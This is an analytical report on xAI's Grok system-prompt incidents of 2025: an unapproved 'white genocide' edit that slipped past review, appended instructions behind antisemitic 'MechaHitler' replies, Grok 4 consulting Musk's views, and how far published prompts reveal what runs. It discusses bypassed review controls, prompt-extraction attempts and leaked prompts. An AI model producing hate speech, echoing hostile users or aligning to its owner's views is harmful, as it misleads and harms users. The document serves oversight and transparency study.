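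A connection between the South Africa replies and the Holocaust answer is still plausible. The wording that Grok gave Tufekci reportedly included a general order to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that Grok may have applied this to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. But that wording is unreliable, and the dates don't fit the theory neatly, because the South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday and the Holocaust answer is from Thursday. If one edit caused both, xAI may have removed it in stages, or some copies of the old prompt may have stayed in use. By 21 May, Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

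### Three promises

xAI's statement included three remedies:

1. **Public prompts.** "Starting now, we are publishing our Grok system prompts openly on GitHub." The public would be able to review every change to the prompts and give feedback.
2. **Compulsory review.** xAI would add checks and measures to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
3. **Monitoring.** A team working around the clock would respond to incidents with Grok's answers that automated systems had not caught.

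Of compulsory review, monitoring and publication, only review is designed to stop a bad edit before users see its effects. Monitoring shortens the time a bad edit stays live, which matters when someone makes one outside working hours, such as at 3:15 a.m. Publication lets outsiders read the prompt without having to extract it from Grok, but it helps only while the public file matches the one in use, and someone who can bypass review may also be able to bypass publication.

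Before xAI's announcement, DiResta, a researcher who studies online propaganda, had been calling for public prompts with a record of each version. She thought xAI's plan could be a good step, or could be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. She also wanted companies to disclose when they manually adjust a model after training in response to the news or an executive's decision. xAI's promises did not cover such disclosures. According to The Decoder, Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about controls other than the prompt.

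### What "unauthorized" explains

xAI called the edit unauthorized, attributing it to someone acting against company policy. This responded to the accusation that the company itself had decided to spread the claim. xAI did not identify the person or, as Gizmodo noticed, say that they were an employee, although its promise to restrict what employees can do suggests they were.

Gizmodo suspected Musk, but acknowledged that it had no proof and that staff might have acted on their own after seeing Grok contradict him over the crosses. Babuschkin had cleared Musk in February. The May statement doesn't mention him, but that isn't evidence that he was involved.

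How the person got access matters more for preventing another incident. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person could have such extensive access or why the change at first went unnoticed. Review may have been a custom that anyone with access to the right server could skip, in which case xAI needed a technical barrier. Or a barrier may have existed and someone misused its emergency override, which would call for tighter control of the override. Because xAI did not say which happened, outsiders could not judge whether "additional checks" would be enough.

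Approval does not make an edit safe either. xAI authorized the death-penalty line, and it still failed when users slightly reworded the question. If a reviewer had skimmed and approved the May text, Grok would have sent the same replies about baseball and kittens. Raghavan's explanation of the Gemini failure had large gaps, but it at least described how the system had gone wrong. In its statement, xAI said that someone had bypassed the review but not how, and it said almost nothing about why the edit changed Grok's replies as it did.

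### What February should have taught xAI

The public learned less about the May edit than about the February one, though xAI said more in May about preventing another. After the February edit, users extracted its exact wording, and an engineer's casual posts revealed the employee's motive and something about how the edit got past the reviewers. In May, xAI issued a formal statement that gave the edit's precise time and a list of remedies, but not its wording or a motive.

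The May edit came 80 days after Babuschkin said the system was working. He was partly right, since users found the February line and xAI removed it quickly. But this left the public to catch mistakes that were already live. Blaming a newcomer's grasp of company culture also understated the problem, since any employee with the same access could make a similar change for their own reasons.

xAI may have tightened its procedures between the two episodes. It referred in May to an existing review process for prompt changes, and nobody outside the company knows whether this was the same process that had missed the February line. If xAI did improve it, the improvement was still something that one person could get around.

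After the February edit, xAI knew enough to take some inexpensive precautions. It could have set its servers to refuse any new prompt until a second person had approved it, which might have blocked the May edit. It could have shown prompt changes to reviewers separately from the rest of an update, so that they would not overlook a one-sentence change. It could also have used a text search to flag new lines containing Musk's name for closer review, although this would not have caught an instruction on South Africa.

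Testing would have helped more in May than in February. The February line affected a small set of questions about misinformation, and a tester who didn't know to ask them would have seen nothing wrong. In May, South Africa came up in nearly every thread, according to VentureBeat, so an employee who sent the edited chatbot a few dozen ordinary questions about sport and television would very probably have seen the fault within minutes.

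## The July 2025 rewrites of Grok's instructions

In May, xAI could attribute Grok's behaviour to one unapproved edit. Between 4 and 15 July, however, the company loosened Grok's instructions, switched off its replies, apologised, removed a permission, put a similar one back and patched a new model that it had released in the meantime. Some of these changes overlapped, which is the main reason outsiders can't say for certain what made Grok praise Hitler.

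### From "improved" to "MechaHitler"

Musk had been unhappy with Grok's politics for weeks. In June, Grok wrote that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that multiple studies support. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use as training material. The replies Czopek lists include claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

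On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users would notice a difference. In the announcement as Maginative quotes it, he did not say whether xAI had changed the model, the instructions or both.

The published instructions did change around that weekend, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Willison reproduces the wording in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. The line about the media ends with "No need to repeat this to the user", so users would not normally learn that Grok had discounted press reports.

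The Decoder dates the "politically incorrect" line to 6 July, but Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that xAI changed the prompt on Monday 7 July. Users soon complained that Grok had shifted to the right. In one answer, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time that Monday, xAI released the code update that brought back the outdated instructions. The next day, Grok replied to a thread about a troll account named Cindy Steinberg that had called children killed in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with "Every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase about Jewish names. When users asked what it meant, Grok wrote that people with such names kept appearing in far-left activism.

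Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler. It then described rounding people up and sending them to camps, and presented how thorough this would be as an advantage. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* cites an NBC News report that Grok responded approvingly to antisemitic memes.

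xAI disabled the replies at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update. That evening a post on Grok's account announced that xAI was removing posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The shutdown was not quite complete, since The Decoder found that Grok sometimes still replied with images. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports that xAI was still removing posts on Wednesday.

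Grok's offensive replies targeted politicians as well as Jews. Maginative reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and that Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. The range of targets suggests that Grok had become less restrained in general, and wasn't just repeating one bad answer.

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He launched Grok 4 the same day.

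### The apology of 12 July

xAI apologised in a thread on Grok's account late on Friday night by American clocks, when it was already 12 July in Europe. A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces most of it. In it, xAI blamed a change to code "upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that handles a post before the model sees it, and described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model".

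According to this account, a program caused the failure by adding extra instructions to the system prompt; nobody had edited the prompt itself to produce it. The mandatory review of prompt edits that xAI had promised in May might therefore have missed the added instructions.

The program appended 11 instructions. xAI blamed the three already described, which concerned offending people, matching a post's tone and sounding human. Two others could also have contributed. One called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for speaking one's mind whatever others think). The other called it "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the published prompt had contained a similar warning for two months, so that warning was evidently not enough by itself to make Grok praise Hitler.

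Another appended line told Grok not to provide links or citations. The published prompt allowed politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok could follow both instructions by making such a claim without citing evidence, which would make it harder for readers to notice if it had none. xAI's thread does not discuss how the old and new instructions might have interacted.

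In the thread, xAI also describes the tests it runs before releasing changes to Grok on X. They include red-teaming and trying the special system prompt "against the distribution of personas on X", presumably to see how Grok treats different kinds of users. xAI doesn't say whether it ran these tests on the update of 7 July. Either the tests missed a failure that users triggered within a day, or xAI released a code change without the checks it calls standard.

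xAI deleted the appended instructions and replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that Grok now answered them properly. Replaying them was a sensible check, because it used real cases and not just invented ones. It can't show how Grok would handle a different provocation, though, and xAI did not publish the results. The company also announced new monitoring systems and "pre-release processes", without describing either.

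In July, xAI attributed Grok's behaviour to a faulty update and did not claim that anyone had made it without permission. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI attributed the July behaviour to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation in May.

### Three commits in one week

While xAI investigated the appended instructions, it also edited the published ones. Neumann and colleagues reproduce excerpts from three commits to the prompt for a function called "Ask Grok".

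| Date | Commit | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | c5de4a1 | The instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if well substantiated | |
| 12 July | 82a9ce7 | | "Your response can be politically incorrect as long as it is well substantiated", and encouragement to make fair criticisms |
| 15 July | e6157db8 | A line giving Grok a dry sense of humour, permitting vulgarity and telling it to "never parrot the crap from context" | "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI |

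Grok was therefore without permission to be politically incorrect for only three days. The new wording is somewhat milder, since "can be" allows such claims while the earlier "should not shy away" pushed Grok towards them. Both versions require the claims to be well substantiated. xAI restored so much of the original line on the date of its apology, which would be odd if it had concluded that the line was dangerous. It may instead have deleted the line on 9 July as a precaution, before its investigation had finished, and then concluded that it was harmless. This explanation fits the apology better, because the apology does not mention the line.

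The instruction not to "parrot the crap from context" looks like a crude attempt to stop the echoing that xAI had diagnosed. xAI removed it on 15 July, perhaps because the code at fault was gone by then or because the company disliked the tone.

Accounts differ on what else happened on 15 July. The Decoder, summarising The New York Times, reports that xAI "reversed course again" that day and brought back an earlier prompt permitting politically incorrect answers. Neumann and colleagues' excerpts show the permission already back on 12 July. Both could be right if xAI dropped it again in between, or if the 15 July edit restored the older, stronger wording. The excerpts from e6157db8 don't mention political incorrectness, so they don't resolve the difference. The return on 12 July is better documented because it can be traced to the text of a particular commit.

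xAI kept separate prompts for separate products, which may also have caused confusion. On 11 July, two days after the first commit, Willison (*Grok*, 2025) found the deleted line in Grok 4's prompt and was surprised to see it there after the "MechaHitler" episode. xAI had removed the permission from one prompt, but its newest model still had it.

xAI then amended Grok 4's version. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of the prompt that a third party posted online, requires politically incorrect claims to rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also tells Grok to treat viewpoints from X users as biased, where the earlier text had mentioned only the media. That is a reasonable response to a failure in which Grok had echoed extremist posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the same lines, along with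 one that lets Grok ignore users who try to force a partisan answer.

### Why the causes can't be separated

Before xAI apologised, Willison's best guess was that the published lines from that weekend were the root of the problem. He added a correction on 12 July, when xAI blamed different text that was missing from its published prompts. His original guess is still consistent with xAI's account, because both sets of instructions were active during the 16 hours. The periods were roughly as follows, in Pacific time.

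| Period | Weekend's published lines | Appended old lines | Grok's behaviour on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to 4 July | Absent | Absent, on xAI's account | Answers that Musk considered too close to the mainstream press |
| About 6 July to 11 p.m. on 7 July | Present | Absent | Complaints of a shift to the right |
| 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | Present | Present | Antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler |
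| From 12 July | Similar permission restored | Absent | Replies resumed, with Grok calling "MechaHitler" a bug |

The comparison supports xAI's explanation. Grok's answers became far worse after the old lines took effect, and accounts of that week describe no similar wave after a similar permission returned on 12 July. But the published lines had been in use without the old ones for only a day or two, and people were not posting the same provocations throughout. The wording after 12 July was also milder, and xAI was watching closely.

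The evidence doesn't include a period in which Grok ran on the old lines without the weekend's additions, though there may have been one earlier. xAI calls the old instructions "deprecated", a programmers' word for something that should no longer be used, so Grok had presumably run on them before. If they were harmless then, something else must have contributed to the July failure, such as the weekend's lines or a change to the model. xAI hasn't disclosed when the old instructions were last in use or how Grok behaved under them.

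xAI could have settled much of this with its ablations, by feeding the same threads to four versions of Grok: one with both sets of instructions, one with neither, and one with each set alone. Counting the antisemitic replies from each would show whether the old lines were enough or whether the combination mattered. The apology reports only which lines xAI identified. If the company left the weekend's lines in place throughout its experiments, it would have learned what the old lines added to them, but not what the old lines would have done alone.

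Musk's explanation put more of the responsibility on users, and xAI's thread likewise attributes the shutdown to "increased abusive usage". This is partly true, since the question about which historical figure should deal with the problem invited an outrageous answer. As screenshots spread, more people probably tried the same thing. But Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. Trolls had also had access to Grok for months, so they don't explain why it produced these responses on 8 July in particular.

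Research on Grok's ordinary behaviour gives more support to the explanation that users provoked it. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok on X between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09 percent) as toxic. Three annotators read the flagged replies and found that they were rarely unprompted. Most came after a user asked Grok to play a character, or swore at Grok and it copied the style.

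Copying a hostile user is close to what xAI described in July, and at least one of the abusive replies dates from March. The copying could come from a habit learned in training or from an instruction to match the user's tone, and the collection isn't enough to tell which. The collection is also poor evidence about 8 July itself, because the software flagged no identity attacks in the seven months, although Grok publicly praised Hitler during that time. Migliarini and colleagues warn that moderators may have removed the worst replies before the researchers could collect them, so the true rate is probably higher.

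Retrieved posts are hard to separate from provocation, because users on X often provoke Grok through posts that it reads. xAI said the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. Grok's own replies were also public, so once "MechaHitler" was circulating, Grok could have picked up the name from a thread or a search and repeated it, which would have made the episode partly self-sustaining. This is a guess about 8 July, but xAI confirmed that something similar happened with Grok 4 a few days later.

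The remaining explanation is training. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, arguing that a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Bicking thought that even if the edit set off the behaviour, Grok must have had weaker safety training to be affected so badly. Hall, an expert interviewed in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), said that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" but predict the next word. Hall still thought the prompt changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

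Musk's remark about "garbage" in the foundation model, made on the day of the apology, seems to contradict xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the model, but both could be true. An instruction can determine when a model starts producing antisemitic text, while training determines whether it readily produces such text at all. Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler", so he probably spent hours on the prompt to get the politics he wanted as well as to prevent another disaster.

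xAI's best evidence for blaming the instructions is its statement that no other service using a Grok model was affected. If the weights had been the whole cause, the trouble should have appeared elsewhere too. But Grok's other services mostly answer people in private, outside the hostile threads on X, and a bad reply there might never become public. The statement therefore weakens the case for training as the sole cause without removing it as a contributor.

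The old instructions probably did trigger the outbreak, given how soon it followed them. A model with stronger safety training might not have reacted this way to the same instructions, and users and their posts supplied much of the material. It is still unclear how much the lines added over the weekend contributed. Grok wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", but this was no better evidence of the cause than its explanations in May.

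### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Grok 4 could search the web and X before answering, and it displayed a summary of its reasoning. Within two days of the launch, users noticed that it sometimes looked for Musk's opinion first. Willison asked it to name, in one word, the side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Its reasoning summary included the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

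Grok often searched for Musk's views before answering, but not always. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about whether to colonise Mars. When another user asked the question about Israel, Grok instead looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok did not consult Musk's views on the best type of mango, so it seems to have consulted them mainly for political or social judgments.

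To check for a hidden instruction, Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all parties to a controversy. A hidden instruction was still possible, because chatbots can recite their prompts incompletely and the events of 8 July had just shown that Grok could receive instructions that were not in its published prompt. However, Grok repeated its prompt readily, and its behaviour suggested another explanation.

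When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran five searches, ignored the request for a one-word answer and produced a table of arguments from both sides. An instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should have affected both questions, since they were about the same subject. Willison guessed that Grok 4 "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when someone asked for its opinion, it searched for Musk's. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this behavior.

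xAI's statement of 15 July gave nearly the same explanation, adding that the model had searched in order to "align itself with the company". xAI had an obvious interest in denying that it had told Grok to do this, but Willison's independent test makes the denial believable.

xAI had already called the behaviour "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" in a developer's comment in the prompt and promised "a fix to the underlying model", The Decoder reported on 13 July. In the meantime, xAI edited the prompts. The line about independent analysis from commit e6157db8 instructed Grok not to base its responses on Musk's stated beliefs, and to give its own reasoned perspective if asked about such preferences.

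The edit left Grok's tendency to search for Musk's views in the model's weights. xAI announced the edit without reporting how often Grok had done this before or after the change.

xAI made a separate edit to address the web searches that had led Grok 4 to give "MechaHitler" as its surname. Willison (2025) found that the new line was an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. The line was already in the copy of the prompt dated 13 July, two days before xAI's statement. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because users could still get Grok to look itself up by telling it to.

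## What publishing Grok's prompts showed and left out

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, when it explained the "white genocide" replies. It put them in a public repository, a collection of version-controlled files, called grok-prompts. Neowin (2025) reported that this was the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public, but Anthropic had done so earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic released one prompt in March 2024 and has regularly published those for its Claude apps since that August.

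xAI's format was more convenient, because GitHub shows exactly which lines each commit changed. Anthropic lists its prompts by date on an ordinary web page. To compare them in the same way, Willison had an AI tool split the page into files and give each one an invented commit date.

### What a reader can see

SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, lists prompts for the Grok 3 chat assistant, the bot that replies on X, the summaries written by the research feature DeepSearch, and the Grok Explain function on X. The files are templates, which software turns into a finished prompt when a conversation starts. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by a group of AI forecasters, quotes the start of the Grok 3 file, which includes a line saying that Grok can search the web and X. The software leaves this line out if search is off, and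 it includes another line only if Grok's memory is on. A reader therefore can't tell from the template which of these lines Grok received in a particular conversation.

The commits xAI published on GitHub showed what changed in Grok's prompts but not why. In July 2025 xAI gave its reasons in a post on X and, as Willison noted at the time, referred readers to GitHub for the details. Readers had to match the post to the commits to find the reason for a change. The post didn't cover every change, so the return of the "politically incorrect" permission on 12 July is still open to interpretation.

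xAI also published no systematic evaluations of its July edits. Neumann and colleagues write that developers rarely report such evaluations of their system prompts. Readers could see that xAI had told Grok to rely on "independent analysis", but they couldn't tell whether Grok then did so more often.

xAI's May statement, which IT-Online reprints, had also invited comments. On GitHub people can leave them by opening an issue, which is a comment or complaint, or a pull request, which proposes an edit. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests for the prompts. People evidently used the channel, but these figures leave out any requests that xAI had already closed, so they don't show how often it responded. In May 2026, SourcePulse rated the project's responsiveness as "Inactive".

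### What outsiders found in July

The repository was most useful in July 2025. In February, xAI did little to stop Grok from revealing its prompts, which Fortune described as "left open for users to review". But users had to get Grok to recite them, and a chatbot can recite its instructions incorrectly. By July, anyone could read the file. xAI added the lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims around 6 July, and a Fortune reporter described them on 8 July. On 10 July, PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the holiday weekend.

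Once xAI published Grok's prompts, people could cite the actual wording when they argued about what caused Grok's behaviour. Researchers could also give the published text to a model and measure its effect.

But finding the lines quickly did not prevent the failure. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line only after switching off Grok's replies, and it later blamed other text that wasn't in the repository.

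### The instructions that were missing

The repository contained only one of the five instructions, or sets of instructions, most closely linked to the failures.

| Instruction | In the repository? | How outsiders learned the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's rule about variety, February 2024 | No, Google has no equivalent | Gemini printed a version that Google never confirmed |
| Line protecting Musk and Trump, February 2025 | No, the repository did not exist yet | Grok printed it, and xAI confirmed the edit |
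| "White genocide" edit, May 2025 | No | Grok gave an unconfirmed version |
| "Politically incorrect" line, July 2025 | Yes | They read the file |
| Old lines that returned on 7 July 2025 | No | xAI quoted them in its apology |

The missing May text is the easiest of these gaps to fill, since xAI would only need to add one old file. The AI Futures Project essay reprints the version that Grok gave users, which tells Grok to accept "white genocide" as real and to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". If the text is genuine, it explains why the subject came up in replies about baseball and kittens, but a footnote in the essay warns that Grok may have made it up.

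The July gap is harder to fix. Willison said xAI updated the repository manually, called that process "clearly not adequate for the job", and recommended automatic updates whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

Updating the published prompts automatically would prevent delays and forgotten files. It might still have missed the July lines because, according to xAI, a separate program added them to the prompt. To include such text, xAI would have to publish the complete prompt as the model receives it, with users' messages removed.

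AI Futures Project argued in a May essay that if the prompt is public, nobody can slip in an order like the one about South Africa "without everyone knowing". But it also mentioned in a footnote a suggestion that the May order came through a peripheral tool, which would make publishing the prompt a "red herring". There is no good evidence that this happened in May, but something very similar happened in July. The essay's main claim is therefore too strong, although publishing the prompt does make the simplest kind of tampering easier to notice.

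Outsiders can try to check the published file by asking the chatbot for its prompt, but this is unreliable. In July 2025 an anonymous user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, a version available only on a $300-a-month plan. Grok replied that it couldn't show its prompt, and answered yes when the user asked whether its instructions forbade this. Willison at first took this as a retreat from xAI's policy of openness. He then added that the website might have failed to display the text, because another user got what looked like a prompt by asking for different formatting. Later he wrote that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search and repeated it, and an outsider couldn't tell which explanation was right.

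### No updates since November 2025

xAI's GitHub page in September 2026 gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to grok-prompts. The company was still using GitHub, and had updated both its coding tool and the algorithm behind X's main feed on 10 September 2026. The prompts had gone almost ten months without a change, whereas xAI had made at least three commits in a single week of July 2025.

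The published Grok prompts are probably out of date, because xAI is unlikely to have stopped editing them. It had been making much more frequent edits than Anthropic, which itself revises its prompts substantially from release to release. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its public chatbots. He had followed xAI's repository closely the previous summer, so he presumably no longer counted it.

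In May 2025, DiResta warned that xAI's openness might end once it became embarrassing. xAI continued the updates for four months after the July scandal and then stopped, which doesn't fit her prediction very well. Its reason is unknown. The person who maintained the files may have left or moved to other work, for example.

xAI's formal policies would not have required it to continue. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) lists information that it "may publish": reviews of whether it follows the framework, benchmark results, figures on its own use of AI, and employee surveys. Prompts are not on the list, and xAI reserves the right to redact what it does publish to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. The framework of June 2026, by xAI (2026), makes no commitment to publish prompts either. Yet both documents count system prompts among xAI's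 safeguards, because they instruct the model to refuse dangerous requests. Without the current prompt, an outsider can't check whether that safeguard is in place or what it tells the model.

Transparency ratings can miss this kind of decline. In December 2025, the *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index by the Stanford research centre CRFM, gave xAI the point for disclosing a system prompt, on the grounds that the repository "suffices". The criterion requires the full text for at least one product but does not require the company to keep it current. xAI scored zero on most of the other criteria, including one for explaining how it labels and retires versions of its model.

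xAI still publishes things in response to criticism. In July 2026, users discovered that its coding tool, Grok Build, could upload the entire folder in which they ran it. One person reported losing control of passwords, documents and photos in this way. xAI disabled the feature and soon released all of the tool's code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded the files. As in May 2025, the company was quicker to publish its files than to explain the fault.

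### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic has kept publishing its prompts for longer than xAI, but what it publishes is also incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared five official prompts with leaked versions, which differ in the subjects they cover as well as in length.

| | Official prompts | Leaked versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |
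| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |

They also measured what share of the official text's five-word sequences appeared word for word in the leaks. The share was between 76 and 94 percent in four of the pairs and 38 percent in the fifth. A high share is weak evidence that a leak is genuine, since anyone inventing a leak could start by copying the official prompt. The software that sorted the text by subject was also fairly crude, and got 35 of 48 passages right in a small check. Still, the difference in length is so large that Anthropic is very likely leaving out a great deal.

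Most of the extra text is instructions for using the model's tools. The Future of Life Institute says Willison had already pointed out this omission in 2025, and adds that the published prompts don't cover the service Anthropic sells to programmers. Tool instructions can determine which sources a chatbot reads and which it ignores. The line that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was reportedly in the part of its prompt about search results. If xAI had followed Anthropic's practice in February 2025, it could have published Grok's prompt without that line.

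Publishing only the shorter text has a practical benefit, because a reader who wants to know how Claude handles politics will find it more easily in 3,000 words than in 20,000. But the selection makes the prompt look more concerned with safety than the full version probably is, which will mislead readers who don't know about the omission.

When the Future of Life Institute compared the companies in July 2025, neither Google nor OpenAI had published anything comparable to the prompts xAI released for Grok. A remark by Willison in April 2026 suggests that Google still hadn't started publishing Gemini's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* does set out in detail how its models should behave, whereas Stanford CRFM gave xAI no credit for explaining which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits.

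Google did not publish its 2024 instruction after the pause, so people repeat an unconfirmed version as fact. AI Futures Project, for example, traces the pictures to a line telling Gemini to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities if I forgot to do so". If Google had published the real instruction, people could have checked whether it contained an exception for history.

### Which version is running?

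A company that publishes its chatbot's complete prompt can still change the chatbot in other ways without telling anyone. A change is a silent update if no public notice ties it to a version and a date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies in August 2026 on how well outsiders can follow such changes, using 29 questions on matters such as change logs, version names and whether published safety tests can be linked to the model in use.

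OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 possible points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Google received 18 and xAI 15, close to the average of 16.4. The questions about chatbot versions applied to seven of the nine companies, and none of the seven identifies the exact version behind its chatbot. No company published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model the company tested is the one it serves.

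Unannounced model changes can make commits to Grok's prompt hard to interpret. Suppose xAI edits the prompt on a Tuesday, replaces the model that night without saying so, and Grok's answers change on Wednesday. The published edit will look like the cause when it may have had no effect.

The scores are preliminary. One person assigned them, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores don't cover the content of system prompts, which Abraham and Bucknall left out because outsiders can't inspect the prompts companies actually use. That applies even to xAI and Anthropic, which publish prompts, because outsiders can't confirm that a published file matches what the company sends to the model. The scorecard therefore doesn't show whether xAI's repository made Grok's instructions easier to follow than Gemini's. It almost certainly did in the summer of 2025, at least for the lines xAI included.

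### Who wants disclosure

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency. Participants cared especially about privacy and freedom from bias, and also wanted some control over the prompts, though how much depended on the behaviour. The survey was small, and participants gave up nothing by saying they wanted more information. Few of them would probably read a long prompt, but they wouldn't all need to, because a few journalists and programmers read Grok's prompts in July 2025 and told others what was in them.

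The US government has given companies a commercial reason to disclose their system prompts. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and lets sellers support a claim of neutrality by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues mention such mandates as part of a wider demand by governments and researchers for openness.

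A prompt is useful but insufficient evidence that a chatbot is neutral. It could reveal an obvious instruction to favour someone, such as the February line about Musk and Trump. But in July xAI told Grok to make well-substantiated claims and use a range of sources, and Grok was soon advising against electing Democrats. An agency would learn more by also testing the model's answers. Disclosing a prompt to an agency also doesn't necessarily make it public.

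### The case for secrecy

Neumann and colleagues write that companies keep prompts private to prevent attacks that insert false instructions, to stop users from getting around safety rules, and to protect proprietary methods. Someone who knows the exact wording of a rule can look for a request that it doesn't cover, or write a fake instruction in the same style.

Keeping prompts secret protects against manipulation only partly, because prompts leak. Of the 62 companies whose prompts Patsakis and colleagues collected, more than half included some defence against manipulation, but most of those relied only on telling the model not to reveal its instructions. A determined attacker can often get around that. Secrecy probably slows some attackers down, since leaks can be incomplete or wrong. It is a more reliable obstacle to ordinary users, who can't easily find a leak or judge whether it's real.

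AI Futures Project proposes redacting text that is dangerous to publish. A company could black out a list of bomb-making techniques, for example, if it explained what was missing and had outside experts confirm that the section contained nothing else. This approach seems to suit the cases in this history. The known wording of Grok's faulty instructions would not help anyone build a weapon. The instructions were mainly embarrassing, which is not a good reason to keep them secret.

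Trade secrets are a more serious concern for some products, since companies reuse each other's prompts. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding tool. Such copying was concentrated in a few pairs of products. A company could lose much more by giving competitors thousands of words of carefully tested tool instructions than by publishing a paragraph on how its chatbot should discuss politics. xAI released its prompts under a licence that requires anyone who publishes a modified version to share it on the same terms, though enforcing this against a competitor's private prompt would be difficult.

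A company could also publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project answers that ordinary law already punishes companies that lie to investors and customers, and that protecting whistleblowers would make such a lie riskier. That argument is reasonable when a company has promised that its published prompt is complete and current. It helps less when a company has stopped updating its repository, since an old file with an accurate date isn't a lie. A disclosure rule would need to set a deadline for publishing each change and cover text that other programs add to the prompt.

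Publication might also push companies to influence their chatbots in less visible ways. AI Futures Project accepts that a patient company could train a bias into the model, which would be subtler than Grok's outbursts about South Africa and wouldn't appear in any prompt. It therefore wants companies to publish the specification they train towards, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely have. That would make a deliberate bias harder to hide, but some biases are unintended. Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions apparently came from training, and if nobody at xAI planned it, a specification wouldn't have included it.

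## Measuring what an edit to the instructions changed

Once xAI had published Grok's prompts, outsiders could ask the same model the same questions under an old prompt and a new one, then compare the answers. The July episode was hard to interpret because several things had changed at once, and this method removes much of that problem.

### The New York Times replay

In 2025 The New York Times tested different versions of Grok's instructions with 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API, which lets other programs send text to the model, and supplied the system prompts xAI had used at different dates.

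One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose between them "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, which included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, it answered that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

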